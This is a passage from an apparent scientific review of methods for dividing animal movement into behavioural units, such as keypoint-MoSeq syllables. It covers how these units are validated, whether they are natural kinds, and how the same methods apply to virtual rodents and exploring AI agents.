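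Mlost and colleagues found median segment durations of more than 400 milliseconds for both B-SOiD and VAME. In the comparison by Weinreb and colleagues, the median was between 33 milliseconds (one frame at 30 frames per second) and 100 milliseconds for B-SOiD, VAME and MotionMapper, and about 400 milliseconds for keypoint-MoSeq. The recordings and settings differed, but a gap this large means that neither B-SOiD nor VAME has a fixed typical duration.

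### Repeated runs, other animals and other cameras

A segmentation should not depend heavily on the random seed. Researchers can check this by fitting the model several times and calculating the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between each pair of runs, which is unaffected by how each run numbers its units. *Preliminary analysis of Sus scrofa movement using Hidden Markov Models and Networks* (2025) fitted a model from the same family as MoSeq to wild boar movements, using 20 seeds. For most of the boar, the median agreement between runs was above 0.75.

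Repeated runs can also show which borders between syllables are reliable. Weinreb and colleagues calculated, for each video frame, the share of 20 fits that placed a border there. A border that appears in 18 fits is fairly reliable, whereas one that appears in only three may be due to the random seed.

Behavioural units may be stable across random seeds and still only partly match what the agent is doing. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) repeatedly grouped recordings of robot tasks into ten clusters, using different seeds. On each of four sets of tasks, the average normalised mutual information (NMI) between seeds was between 0.67 and 0.75, more than 1.5 times the NMI between the clusters and the actual tasks.

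Stability across animals is harder to interpret, because individuals differ. Mlost and colleagues compared each unit's median duration across three untreated mice. They found no differences with B-SOiD or behavioural flow analysis, and one each with VAME and keypoint-MoSeq. But nine of VAME's 40 units occurred too rarely to test, as did two in behavioural flow analysis and one in keypoint-MoSeq. B-SOiD's consistency may also partly reflect its small number of units, since broad categories such as "moving" and "still" would hide differences between individuals.

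Changing the recording method reveals more. Weinreb and colleagues filmed the same mice with six cameras and fitted separate models to two-dimensional keypoints, three-dimensional keypoints and depth images. The models placed the boundaries between movements at similar times but classified the movements differently. The two-dimensional model had a single syllable for turning, which the three-dimensional model split into three according to head position. The three-dimensional model also split one rearing syllable into six, and the model fitted to depth images made still finer distinctions. The timing of a mouse's switches between movements therefore seems to be a more robust finding than the number of kinds of movement it has.

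Tracking software is another possible source of error. *vmTracking enables highly accurate multi-animal pose tracking in crowded environments* tracked three mice in one video with two programs of differing accuracy, then ran keypoint-MoSeq on both sets of keypoints. The syllables were nearly identical, which is reassuring, although a single video is a small test.

Researchers can also repeat an analysis with a different segmentation method, as in the Alzheimer's study by Miller and colleagues. The study used VAME, and a second laboratory's analysis with keypoint-MoSeq supported the findings. The second laboratory set the stickiness so that the syllables lasted about as long as VAME's units. But both analyses used the same tracked keypoints, so errors in the tracking could affect both.

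### Motion sensors and dopamine

Human labels are least reliable about when a behaviour starts and ends, so the best way to test a boundary between behaviours is against a measurement that the segmentation program never received. Weinreb and colleagues attached motion sensors to the heads of five mice and recorded about 50 hours of behaviour. A mouse's head often turns or accelerates suddenly when the mouse changes what it is doing. These sudden movements tended to coincide with the start of keypoint-MoSeq's syllables, the short units of behaviour it identifies. They coincided less, or not at all, with the boundaries found by B-SOiD, VAME and MotionMapper.

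Rearing is one example of how the other programs differed from keypoint-MoSeq. A depth camera measured the height of each mouse, and the units from B-SOiD and keypoint-MoSeq predicted it about equally well. But keypoint-MoSeq typically switched syllable only twice per rear, once as the mouse went into it and once as it came out, while B-SOiD split the rear into fragments, switching five to ten times.

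The researchers made a similar comparison with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. They used about 50 hours of recordings from an earlier study that tracked dopamine with a fluorescent sensor in the dorsolateral striatum, an area involved in selecting actions. Dopamine usually rose at the start of a keypoint-MoSeq syllable but was mostly flat at the start of the other programs' units. The researchers then aligned the signal to random moments within each unit instead of to its start. This changed the average dopamine curve for keypoint-MoSeq but made little difference for the other programs, so the starts of their units were often no more informative than other moments within them.

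All four programs nevertheless captured coarse features of movement, such as speed, equally well. With each, almost every unit also had a typical dopamine level, above or below average. Keypoint-MoSeq's advantage was in timing, so it matters most to researchers who study what happens in the brain when behaviour changes, and less to those who only want to know how much time a mouse spends rearing.

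The developers of keypoint-MoSeq ran these tests, and some of the conditions favoured their program. The difference in duration partly reflects the stickiness they chose. An earlier study had linked dopamine in these recordings to syllables from depth MoSeq. Averaging the signal around borders also puts programs that place many borders at a disadvantage. If a program changes label every tenth of a second, most of its borders fall in the middle of a movement, so the average signal looks flat even if a few borders are well placed. Still, the sensors and the dopamine recordings were independent of the keypoints, and the developers report that the other programs remained weak at finding sudden changes in posture across a wide range of settings.

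Different outside signals can support different segmentations of the same animal, so alignment with one signal does not show that 400 milliseconds is the only correct timescale. In another experiment, the team measured the breathing of five mice and fitted models with target durations from about 35 to 300 milliseconds. The shorter units matched the breathing best, because mice move their noses slightly as they sniff.

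### Recordings with no units to find

Like the developers of the original MoSeq, Weinreb and colleagues used artificial data to check whether their program invents structure. They fitted a model with only one rule of movement to their mouse keypoints and used it to generate new keypoints, which never switched from one kind of movement to another. To judge whether the syllables in a fitted model are distinct, the researchers calculated how well each syllable's rule explains the examples of another:

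*C*ₙₘ = average over examples of syllable *n* of [P(example | rule *m*) / P(example | rule *n*)]

If *C*ₙₘ is close to one, the two rules explain those examples about equally well, so the program has probably split one movement in two. If *C*ₙₘ is close to zero, the syllables are distinct. Keypoint-MoSeq found distinct syllables in the real recordings but not in the artificial ones.

This rules out the worst possibility, that the program finds distinct syllables in any data. But the test was fairly easy, because the artificial data followed a single linear rule, which one syllable could describe. Real movement could change smoothly without following a single linear rule. The program would then need several rules to approximate it, and these could look like distinct syllables even though the movement had no boundaries between syllables. A harder test would use artificial movement that is smooth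 but not linear.

Researchers use artificial data with known units to test for the opposite error, failing to find units that exist. They can also measure how short or rare a unit can be before the program misses it. Real recordings can't be used for this because nobody knows all the units in advance.

### What applied studies do

Most users of these programs have no motion sensors or dopamine recordings and rely mainly on inspecting the results. The keypoint-MoSeq documentation recommends checking that syllables have the target duration, that the labels have stopped changing, that the average movements are distinct and recognisable, and that sample videos of each syllable look alike. These checks can reveal a failed fit, but they cannot show that another fit would give the same syllables. The duration check only confirms that the user set the stickiness as intended.

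Ritter and colleagues inspected their syllables unusually carefully in their study of mice alone and in pairs. They watched 24 sample videos of each of the 32 syllables and named it after what most of the videos showed. They chose the names before the analysis, so that the results could not influence them, and published how many videos fitted each name. "Sniffing" fitted 23 of its 24 videos and "turn left" fitted 17. Seven syllables have "unclear" in their names, and one of these is described only as "No clear behavior". Two of the seven were among the eight syllables that changed when the mice were in pairs, so part of the study's main result concerns movements that the researchers could not describe well.

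Naming syllables, even carefully, tests for only one kind of error. It shows how many examples of a syllable are left turns, but not how many of the mouse's left turns the program assigned to other syllables. The same list has several syllables for turning right on the spot, so one kind of turn can be split across syllables.

Other studies differ in how they choose and fit a model. *Subsecond Analysis of Locomotor Activity in Parkinsonian Mice* compared several fitted models before choosing one for all its data. This is sensible if researchers choose the model that fits best, but risky if they choose the one that shows the largest effect. *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* fitted one model to recordings from before and after a brain injury, so that the syllables meant the same thing in both. The model found five syllables in the animals' reaching movements,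 and the researchers discarded two that made up less than 0.5% of the total. The syllables in *Combining supervised and unsupervised analyses to quantify behavioral phenotypes* lasted two to four seconds on average, five to ten times the duration that keypoint-MoSeq's developers recommend for rodents. All three studies used keypoint-MoSeq, but their syllables are not comparable.

### A minimum set of checks

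Takahashi and Azechi recommend testing whether units are stable across repeated fits, animals, sessions and settings, and finding support for their meaning that does not come from the model. In practice, a new repertoire should pass at least these checks:

1. **Blind naming.** People who do not know the results name each unit from randomly chosen examples and report how many fit. A second person then sorts unlabelled examples into the named units.
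2. **Human labels.** At least two people independently label recordings that the researchers did not use to choose the settings. The study reports how well the people agree with each other as well as with the program, by frame and by bout, using a score that corrects for chance.
3. **Repeated fits.** The researchers fit the model with several seeds, report the agreement between runs, and confirm that their main conclusion holds in all of them.
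4. **Other settings.** They repeat the analysis with shorter and longer units, and with more and fewer of them. A conclusion that holds at only one setting needs a reason for that setting that predates the results.
5. **New individuals and sessions.** The units appear in animals and sessions that played no part in fitting the model, and examples from the new recordings still match the names.
6. **Data without units.** The program does not find distinct units in artificial recordings that resemble the real ones but contain no switches.
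7. **An outside measurement.** The units or their borders correspond to something the program did not receive, such as a motion sensor's signal, and do so better than randomly placed borders with the same range of durations.

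## Are the discovered units natural kinds?

A natural kind is a category that reflects a real division in the world and so supports prediction and explanation. Chemical elements are the usual example. Every atom has a whole number of protons, so no element lies between gold and mercury, and knowing that a sample is gold lets a chemist predict its density and melting point. "Warm days" is also a useful category, but people choose its temperature cutoff.

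Behavioural units could be natural kinds, like chemical elements, or divisions that people impose on a continuum, like warm days. The usual checks cannot settle which they are, because a cut-off that people have chosen can also give repeatable results. Weinreb and colleagues favour a realist view of syllables, citing brain experiments as evidence that they are "meaningful units of behavior used by the brain to organize action sequences". However, studies of worms and fly larvae have found no sharp boundaries between the standard behavioural categories for those animals.

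### What a natural kind of behaviour would need

If a syllable such as a low rear is a natural kind, few movements should fall halfway between it and similar syllables. The syllable should recur in other mice, and methods with different assumptions should find it. It should also have a causal role, meaning that some process in the animal produces all low rears or responds to all of them in the same way.

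Philosophers weigh these conditions differently. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* (2013), argues that a natural kind is a category with a place in the world's network of causes. Gold is an example, because its number of protons gives rise to its other properties. Khalidi allows kinds to have fuzzy edges, so a low rear could be a natural kind even if some movements lie between it and a sniff, as long as low rears share causes or effects.

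In *Kinds of behaviour* (2008), Robert Aunger and Valerie Curtis define kinds by evolutionary function, as the systems that natural selection shaped to produce behaviour, such as reflexes, drives and planning. A mouse may make the same turn while looking for food and while fleeing, so a turn defined only by its form would not be a kind in their sense.

Jacqueline Sullivan doubts that the neuroscience of cognition is on course to find natural kinds. She argues in *Neuroscientific kinds through the lens of scientific practice* (2016) that laboratories study capacities such as memory with different tasks and definitions, and do too little to coordinate them. Two laboratories can therefore use the same name for different things. Her argument is about mental capacities, but a similar worry applies to syllables, because laboratories choose their own cameras, keypoints and target durations.

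Calling behaviour discrete can mean that an animal changes abruptly from one movement to the next, or that its movements fall into separate types with little in between. A violinist can start and end each note sharply but play any pitch, so the notes have clear boundaries without falling into separate types. Most of the evidence for syllables concerns abrupt changes, while most of the evidence against natural kinds concerns the lack of separate types, so both could be correct.

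### Striatal activity during syllables

Realists argue that the brain itself builds behaviour out of syllables. Their premises are that mice change movement abruptly and repeat the same movements, that their brain activity differs from syllable to syllable, and that they can learn to repeat a single syllable.

The depth recordings and motion sensors described earlier support the claim about abrupt changes in mouse behaviour. Weinreb and colleagues found similar changes in rats that wore reflective markers. One of the rats' syllables was specific to lever pressing, a recognisable movement that recurs even though rats did not evolve with levers. For Aunger and Curtis, the natural kind would be whatever system makes the rat seek a reward, rather than the press itself.

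The main evidence on brain activity comes from a study of the dorsolateral striatum by Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2018), *The Striatum Organizes 3D Behavior via Moment-to-Moment Action Selection*. The output neurons of this brain region form two pathways. In a common model, the direct pathway promotes the chosen action and the indirect pathway suppresses unwanted ones. The researchers gave these neurons proteins that glow when the cells are active, then recorded the glow while mice explored an arena and depth MoSeq labelled their movements. The mice used 41 syllables, each more than 1% of the time.

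Activity in both pathways dipped just before a mouse switched syllable and rose just afterwards. On average, it began to change 50 to 75 milliseconds before the new syllable started. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the syllable from the activity of individual neurons. With 300 neurons from each pathway, the classifier was right 24.2% of the time, compared with 3.2% by chance. When they merged the syllables into ten broad types, it was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 11.7% by chance.

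The classifier misidentified about three-quarters of individual syllables, but 600 neurons are a small sample of the striatum, so this is weak evidence against the realist view. A more serious problem is that decoding can succeed even if the brain has no borders between syllables. Suppose the neurons tracked the height of the mouse's back. A classifier could use their activity to tell rears from pauses, but it could equally well tell "low", "medium" and "high" apart using arbitrary cut-offs chosen by a researcher.

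Some striatal neurons track movement continuously. Rueda-Orozco and Robbe (2013), in *Striatal ensembles continuously represent animals kinematics and limb movement dynamics*, recorded from the same area in rats that had practised a running routine on a treadmill for at least two months. The firing of many neurons followed the rats' limb movements or other measures of their motion. Markowitz and colleagues also found that syllables with similar movements tended to have similar neural activity. When they combined the pathways, the correlation between differences in movement and differences in neural activity was 0.48. Neurons that track posture would produce this pattern whether or not syllables have natural borders.

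Another finding is harder to explain by posture alone. Striatal activity during the same syllable was higher when the mouse had reached it by a rare transition than by a common one, even after the researchers accounted for the speed of the preceding movement. This suggests that the striatum also represents the order of syllables, although a mouse may begin a syllable in a slightly different posture after a rare transition.

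The researchers then damaged the dorsolateral striatum in other mice. These mice used a similar set of syllables, with similar movements, but in a more random order. The order of syllables is therefore at least partly separate from their form, as one would expect if syllables were building blocks. But this also means that the dorsolateral striatum is not needed to produce the syllables, so any neural process that defines a particular syllable, such as a low rear, must be somewhere else.

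*Cortical and striatal circuits together encode transitions in natural behavior* found a similar split in grooming. Activity in the cortex and striatum reflected which grooming phase was ending and which was starting, but the researchers found no direct link between firing patterns and how long each phase lasted. Neural evidence of a switch between units is therefore not necessarily evidence about the whole unit that follows.

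*Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (Mazzucato, 2022) reviews evidence that brain activity itself can move through discrete states. In one task, rats poked their noses into a port, waited, then left to collect water. Neurons in the secondary motor cortex, which helps to plan movements, fired in steady patterns that lasted from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds. Particular patterns reliably came before particular actions. But the researchers identified these patterns with a hidden Markov model, which always returns discrete states. The task also consisted of separate steps, so the result may not apply to a mouse wandering in an empty arena.

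### Rewarding one syllable at a time

A later experiment tested whether mice can learn to repeat a particular syllable. Dopamine helps animals learn which actions lead to reward. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) recorded dopamine in mice exploring freely with no task or reward, and Weinreb and colleagues later reused these recordings. When dopamine rose strongly during a syllable, the mouse used that syllable more over the next few minutes.

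However, the dopamine signal did not identify the syllable. Two kinds of rear could have very different average signals, while a turn and an investigation could have similar ones. When the researchers used the signal to distinguish left turns from right turns, they were correct only 51% of the time. Dopamine seems to affect how often the mouse repeats the syllable it has just performed, without encoding which syllable that was.

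The team then built a version of MoSeq that recognised syllables as they happened. Whenever a mouse performed a target syllable, the system switched on a light in its brain. In 20 mice, the light made nerve fibres in the striatum release dopamine in roughly natural amounts. Another 12 mice, the controls, received the light but lacked the light-sensitive protein needed to trigger this release. The researchers repeated the procedure with six different target syllables in each mouse.

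As a group, the 20 mice increased their use of the targets more than the controls did. Nine of them were "learners", meaning their average increase was larger than that of any control mouse. The increase continued in later sessions without the light. Other syllables, including those just before and after the target, did not become more common. The light did not make the mice switch syllables or change how they performed the target.

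The results show that some mice can link dopamine to a movement lasting a fraction of a second and then repeat that specific movement. Such precise learning would be surprising if syllables were a very poor description of what the mice were doing, so this is good evidence that syllables capture differences that matter to the animal.

But another part of the same study shows that trainability does not prove a natural border, because animals can also learn from a division that an experimenter has imposed, so long as they can detect the difference. The researchers released dopamine only when the mouse performed the target syllable at a speed in the top quarter of its usual range, and the mouse later performed it faster. When they rewarded only the slowest quarter, the mouse slowed down. The researchers chose these cut-offs, and no natural border separates the fastest quarter of a movement from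 the rest. Markowitz and colleagues cite a similar effect in zebra finches, where dopamine can shift the pitch of a note in the bird's song.

A stronger test would also reward mice for repeating artificial units, such as movements that run from the middle of one syllable to the middle of the next. These units would need to last as long as real syllables and occur as often. If mice learned to repeat real syllables much more easily, the borders between syllables would probably matter to the brain. If they learned both equally well, the experiment would show only that mice can learn to repeat short stretches of movement.

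### A continuum in worms

Biologists sort the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans* around food into three types. A roaming worm travels quickly and fairly directly, a dwelling worm moves slowly and often reverses, and a quiescent worm stays still. In *The Geometry of Locomotive Behavioral States in C. elegans*, Gallagher, Bjorness and colleagues (2013) set out to measure quiescence and found evidence against treating these as separate types.

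Researchers filmed worms one at a time, recorded each worm's position once a second, and used a hidden Markov model to divide the recordings into states. When they gave the model standard descriptions of roaming, dwelling and quiescence, it assigned most moments in a typical recording to a single state with nearly 100% confidence. They also noticed that roaming worms moved faster on poor food than on good food. "Roaming" therefore did not always refer to the same behaviour, so the model's confidence was not good evidence for the three types.

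They therefore refitted the model, deriving the states separately from each worm's recording. The 363 recordings, from 49 experiments, produced 1,083 states. Seven numbers described each state, including the worm's average speed and its chance of reversing. If worms had three separate types of movement, the states should have formed three clusters. Instead, they filled most of a triangle, with roaming, dwelling and quiescence towards its corners. The only large gap was between quiescence and roaming.

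Gallagher and colleagues thought it unlikely that measurement noise had blurred real clusters together, because single experiments did produce tight clusters. For example, worms that had fasted for 12 hours and then fed for three alternated between two clearly different states. A plot of only the 80 normal worms had no clear clusters either, so the many mutants in the full data set were probably not filling gaps between normal states. The two-dimensional plot hid little, since it captured 93% of the variation in the seven numbers. When the researchers ran a clustering algorithm, the clusters changed with its settings and sometimes after they added just a few recordings.

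These findings matter for other animals because the intermediate states appeared only when the researchers combined many conditions. From the fasting experiment alone, they would have found two well-separated types. Many studies of mouse syllables record animals in a single bare arena, so clear separation there may not hold across the wider range of situations mice encounter.

Gallagher and colleagues suggest that worms mix three extreme patterns of behaviour in different proportions. One pattern is best for finding food, another for exploiting it and the third for keeping still. This would explain the gap in the triangle, since a worm has no reason to search for food and stay still at the same time.

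Their evidence does not rule out abrupt changes in an individual worm. Each fitted model still assumed two or three discrete states, and the recordings contained large, sudden changes. The researchers also put 14 starved worms on food and watched them for four hours. After the first 15 minutes, each worm's behaviour changed gradually, and the states themselves seemed to drift. The researchers consider the evidence for drift only tentative, because their measure of it may partly reflect how often a worm used each state. They also tracked only the worm's position, and they note that adding posture and feeding might still separate the states.

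### Fly larvae and a simulated larva

Szigeti, Deogade and Webb (2015), in *Searching for motifs in the behaviour of larval Drosophila melanogaster*, looked for separate types in much shorter movements. They described the shape of each animal's midline with three numbers per frame. A program then cut the recordings into actions, each typically running from one fairly straight posture, through a bend, to the next fairly straight posture. This gave 11,613 actions from 33 fruit-fly larvae and 22,066 from worms.

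The program grouped actions by how posture changed over time and chose the number of groups using a statistical score that penalises extra categories. It found two groups in larvae (small head sweeps during crawling, and larger turning manoeuvres) and three in worms (locomotion, turns and passive periods). The results did not support the common distinction between larvae that stop to sweep their heads and larvae that turn.

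The program also calculated the probability that each action belonged to each type. The researchers called an action uncertain if the entropy of these probabilities was more than a quarter of the maximum, and about a quarter of actions were uncertain by this measure. This cut-off is strict. With two types, an action with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04 falls just below it, so an action that the program classified with 90% confidence would count as uncertain. The uncertainty was still meaningful, since the program's labels matched an expert's for 87% of the clear larval actions and only 49% of the uncertain ones.

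Szigeti and colleagues ran their method on a simulated larva to check whether it was merging separate types of behaviour. The simulation came from separate work on how larvae follow smells. The larva switched among three states: moving straight, sweeping its head while moving, and stopping to sweep its head. Its exact movement within each state varied with what it sensed. The method found all three states and labelled the behaviour correctly 94% of the time. The statistical evidence for separate types was also stronger in the simulation than in either real animal.

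The distribution of body bend in the simulation also had two distinct peaks. The researchers checked several measures in real larvae and worms, including head angle and body angle, and each had a single smooth peak.

This control shows that the method can find separate types, but the test was fairly easy. One simulated type of head sweep was larger than the other by design, and body bend was central to the analysis. The method could have missed real types that differed more subtly. It also left out postures in which an animal curled over itself, and the animals had no gradient of smell or food to follow. Szigeti and colleagues acknowledge that separate types might exist in those postures or when animals follow a gradient.

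A convenient cut-off can be mistaken for a fact about the animal. One worm database, for example, counts a bend above 30 degrees as one type of turn and a bend of 15 to 30 degrees as another. The distinction is useful for studying how often worms change direction. But a neuroscientist who treated the two types as distinct behaviours might search for two separate neural circuits when the worm only varies how far it bends.

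Neither of these continuity studies tested mice, and Weinreb and colleagues found that most mouse syllables had distinct rules of movement. However, their score was an average over all examples of a syllable. If a quarter of a syllable's examples fitted a neighbouring syllable as well as their own, and were spread evenly over five neighbours, the score for each neighbour could be about 0.05, which looks like clear separation. An estimate of how many individual mouse movements lie between syllables would be more informative.

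### How units change with the camera and the timescale

Weinreb and colleagues found about 25 syllables in mouse behaviour with two-dimensional keypoints but about 50 with a depth camera, which allows finer distinctions. Neither number is an error, but both depend on how finely the recording allows researchers to divide behaviour, so they don't measure the size of the mouse's repertoire.

The setting can also change the list of units. The same team compared mice in an empty arena with mice that had bedding, chew toys and a shelter. They found 39 syllables across the two settings, and the mice used 21 of them more in one setting than in the other. One syllable more common in the richer arena was "stop and dig", which a study using only an empty arena could easily miss.

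In flies, keypoint-MoSeq divided fast walking into fewer units as the target duration rose. With a short duration, it found six units, each covering part of the stride. With a longer one, it found two, and with the longest, a single unit covered the whole stride. The stride's rhythm of about 12 cycles per second gradually disappeared from the sequence of labels as the target duration increased.

At least two of the three answers are not arbitrary. The two-unit version matches how insects walk, with three legs swinging forward while the other three support the body, then the reverse. Feet leave the ground and land at definite moments, so the borders between the two units have a physical basis. The single unit reflects a real difference between walking and other activities such as grooming. The six units may just be a convenient way to divide a smooth cycle, unless further evidence links each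 one to a particular event in the leg or the nervous system.

The opposite error can occur with changes that take hours. Mazzucato points out that if researchers fit discrete states to a slow, continuous process such as a daily rhythm, the model may produce a long series of states that merely track that process. More data would then justify more states, even though the animal never switched between them.

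### Nested units, mixtures and extended activities

Many researchers take a position between the view that behaviour has a fixed set of natural units and the view that its units are purely labels imposed by researchers. Mazzucato describes behaviour as a hierarchy in which actions lasting less than a second combine into sequences lasting a few seconds. These sequences combine into activities such as foraging, which can last for minutes. The smallest useful unit depends on what a researcher wants to explain.

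The levels can still have a basis in the animal. A worm moves its head from side to side about once a second, completes a crawling wave about every two seconds, and alternates between forward and backward movement over about 20 seconds. Slow activity across much of its nervous system accompanies the longest cycle and controls when faster local activity can occur. In this case, choosing a timescale means choosing which of several real processes to study.

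The units that best predict behaviour can also depend on the timescale. Mazzucato reviews work on fruit flies in which fine-grained actions best predicted what a fly would do in the next moment, while broader groups of actions best predicted its behaviour minutes later. If natural kinds are the categories that support prediction, a fly's behaviour may have more than one valid set of natural kinds.

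Some models combine discrete units with continuous variation. Szigeti and colleagues' method gives each action a probability of belonging to each type, so an intermediate action does not have to be assigned to just one. Weinreb and colleagues mention a version of MoSeq that allows the same syllable to run faster or slower. Such a model would treat a fast rear and a slow one as variations on a single movement, and could describe an animal that switches abruptly between movements but performs each one in many ways.

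Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, defend discrete models without claiming that there is one correct set of units. They cite evidence that the striatum represents syllables and that the prefrontal cortex represents both syllables and longer states such as local investigation and social engagement. They take this as strong support for the view that the models capture real biological structure. But they deliberately ignore continuous variation in movement and concede that their conclusions depend heavily on how finely behaviour is divided.

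One of Vastola and Rajan's measures tests whether a sequence of behaviour would look different if played backwards. If a mouse repeatedly walks, sniffs, rears and then walks again, the reversed order is obviously wrong. But if a researcher merges these behaviours into "active" and calls everything else "inactive", the sequence alternates between two labels and looks the same in both directions. The same behaviour can therefore lead to different conclusions depending on how finely it is labelled. Vastola and Rajan suggest repeating the analysis at several levels of detail, or choosing the level that best balances accuracy against simplicity.

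Simon, Bernardy and Cowie (2020), in *On the “Strength” of Behavior*, reject discrete units as the basis for explaining behaviour. They write about learning theory rather than video analysis, and defend the molar view, which treats behaviour as activities that extend over time and compete for the animal's limited time. A single picture of a rat beside a lever or a fly with a raised leg does not show what the animal is doing. They suggest that psychologists came to think in terms of separate responses partly because their levers and keys turned continuous movement into countable events.

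MoSeq does not classify single pictures, so it avoids the simplest version of this problem. Still, 400 milliseconds may be too short to tell whether a turn belongs to exploration or escape. The molar view is better suited to that question, but it gives no general rule for where one activity ends and another begins, and it does little to explain why mice change movement so abruptly within a second.

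Simon and colleagues also argue that behaviour can have regular patterns with no matching pattern in the brain, and the reverse. Szigeti and colleagues suggest that the nervous system may switch cleanly between states while the mechanics of the body blur those switches in behaviour. So neither the presence nor the absence of a neural correlate can settle what the units of behaviour are without an explanation of how brain activity and behaviour are connected.

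### What experiments could settle

Researchers could test whether mouse syllables form separate types by recording mice when hungry and well fed, alone and in company, and in simple and complex surroundings, then fitting a separate model to each recording. If the movement rules from all these models formed clear clusters, that would be evidence for separate types. If the rules varied continuously, as the worms' states did, mouse syllables would be better described as common points on a continuum.

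Experiments could also test whether the borders between units match changes in brain activity. Researchers could move every border by half a syllable and measure how much worse neural activity predicts the new units. They could also analyse neural activity with methods that allow gradual change, instead of using only models that assume discrete states. An abrupt change in activity at the original borders would be much stronger evidence for the units than the ability to decode their labels from neural activity.

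Researchers cannot settle by collecting more data whether natural kinds must have sharp boundaries, or whether behaviour should be defined by its form or its function. Suppose experiments showed that many movements lie between two syllables, but that mice still learn about each syllable as a unit. On Khalidi's account, the syllables could count as natural kinds because of their causal role, but someone who expected natural kinds to be as distinct as chemical elements would disagree. Aunger and Curtis would still want to know what function the movements serve.

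## From simulated bodies to software agents

The methods developed for animals apply almost unchanged to an AI agent that controls a simulated body, because the body's limbs also move through space. Researchers can read every joint angle and every value in the agent's network, which no experiment on a mouse allows. An agent that works through text and tool calls has no posture, so some assumptions behind the movement models do not hold for it.

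### A virtual rodent

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated rat and studied it as they would an animal. They based its body on measurements of laboratory rats and gave it 38 degrees of freedom that a neural network could control. The network received small images from a camera on the rat's head, along with its joint angles and any contact with its paws.

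They trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network through trial and error to earn more reward. The rat had four tasks: running along a corridor with gaps to jump, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping a ball twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. The network had to infer from the images which task it faced. One part, the core, learned to predict future reward. Another part, the policy, combined the core's output with sensory input to produce movements.

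To find the rat's behaviours, the researchers followed much the same steps as MotionMapper, but without pose tracking. They reduced the joint angles and joint positions to 30 numbers and used wavelets to get 30 more describing how these changed. They made a t-SNE map from the 60 numbers, divided it with a watershed algorithm and named the regions by hand. The map separated rearing, jumping, running, climbing and spinning. The simulated rat galloped at four to five strides per second, as real rats do, although its movements did not match theirs exactly.

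Fast features of movement, at 5 to 25 cycles per second, were similar across the tasks, while slower ones differed more. The agent therefore seems to have reused the same brief movements and combined them differently for each task. Similarly, activity in the network's policy changed within a second and was more alike across tasks, while activity in its core typically changed over one to ten seconds and differed between tasks.

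The researchers tested this division by interfering with the network during the tapping task. Holding 64 units in the last policy layer at their average activity disrupted a spinning jump that the rat used to reach the ball. Doing the same to units in the core left the jump largely intact, but the rat sometimes missed the ball. These results fit how the researchers had trained the network, with the core predicting reward and the policy moving the body.

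Even with complete access to the simulated body and its controller, Merel and colleagues had no ground truth for where one behavioural unit ends and the next begins. They called the natural units of behaviour "unclear and likely manifold", and had to divide the behaviour into 50 clusters with *k*-means to compare it with network activity.

### Imitating real rats

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, trained a later virtual rodent to copy real animals. They recorded 607 hours of rats moving freely, with electrodes in either the motor cortex or the dorsolateral striatum. They used a clustering method to help choose 847 five-second training clips that covered the rats' repertoire. The virtual rodent's neural network received a real rat's movements over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds and learned to produce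 the forces at 38 joints that would reproduce them. It could also copy movements outside the training clips.

The network's activity predicted the rats' neural activity better than any measured feature of their movement did, including pose. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues later fixed a software error that had excluded many neurons (*Author Correction*, 2025). The corrected data had 2,654 neurons from the striatum and 1,177 from the motor cortex, and the conclusions stayed the same.

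This is the same part of the striatum that Markowitz and colleagues linked to syllables. The virtual rodent's controller calculates forces from moment to moment, without a list of syllables, so its success supports the view that the striatum tracks movement continuously. But the researchers compared the controller only with features of movement, which leaves open whether the striatum also signals switches between syllables.

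*MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source successor that runs on a single graphics processor and works with models of a rat, a fly, a worm, a stick insect and a mouse's arm. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reused the part of the network that had learned from recordings of real rats and trained a new part to make the simulated rat run at a set speed. The rat ran with a natural gait but could not exceed about 0.6 metres per second, near the top of the range in the recordings. A network trained from scratch reached 2 metres per second, but with a jittery, unnatural gait. Two agents with the same body and task can therefore have different repertoires if they learned to move in different ways.

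Researchers can also segment what happens inside such a controller. In *Shaped by What's Missing*, Bian, Leonardis and colleagues (2026) applied keypoint-MoSeq to rats' keypoints and to 16 numbers in the controller that represent the next change of pose. They object that MoSeq labels the states first and then treats each transition as an instant between two labels. Their method looks for the sparse paths that connect dense regions of the data. It found about as many of the known transitions as the other methods, and its clusters carried more information about which transition was taking place.

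### Testing exploring agents like animals

Other researchers have put agents through experiments designed for animals. *Neurobehavior of Exploring AI Agents* (Kauvar, Doyle and Haber, 2023) tested Plan2Explore, an agent driven by an internal reward for exploring, in a virtual labyrinth. The agent resembled mice in some respects but was "dramatically less efficient" at exploring it. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) found that mice approached a ball sooner if it appeared after they had explored the empty box than if it had been there from the start. A standard agent took longer to approach the ball when it appeared later. Changing how the agent learned from past experience removed this delay but, unlike the mice, it still did not approach the new ball sooner.

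These comparisons use a few measures chosen in advance. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) instead trained the same predictive model on the paths of agents and of real mice in a labyrinth. For both, paths that covered the maze more evenly gave the model a better organised internal map, with inward and outward movements more clearly separated. The result in mice was only a correlation, but the study shows that one model can describe both kinds of path without changes to its design or settings.

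Test scores alone can miss most of how an agent behaves. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater et al., 2025) provides 900 tasks based on animal experiments, which an agent passes by earning enough reward. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa et al., 2025) compares eight mice with an agent that learned a simulated version of their task. The mice crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at any it caught. Success rates were similar, at 86% of runs for the mice and about 80% for the agent. But the mice waited near the entrance in about 28% of runs, and roughly 70% of their paths followed the walls. The agent never did either, and typically finished in half as many steps.

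Han and colleagues then changed the agent's training to give bad experiences more weight and to penalise uncertain situations. When they counted behaviours again, they found that the new agent waited in about 32% of runs and took nearly as many steps as the mice, though it still used the middle of the arena more.

### From video frames to logged steps

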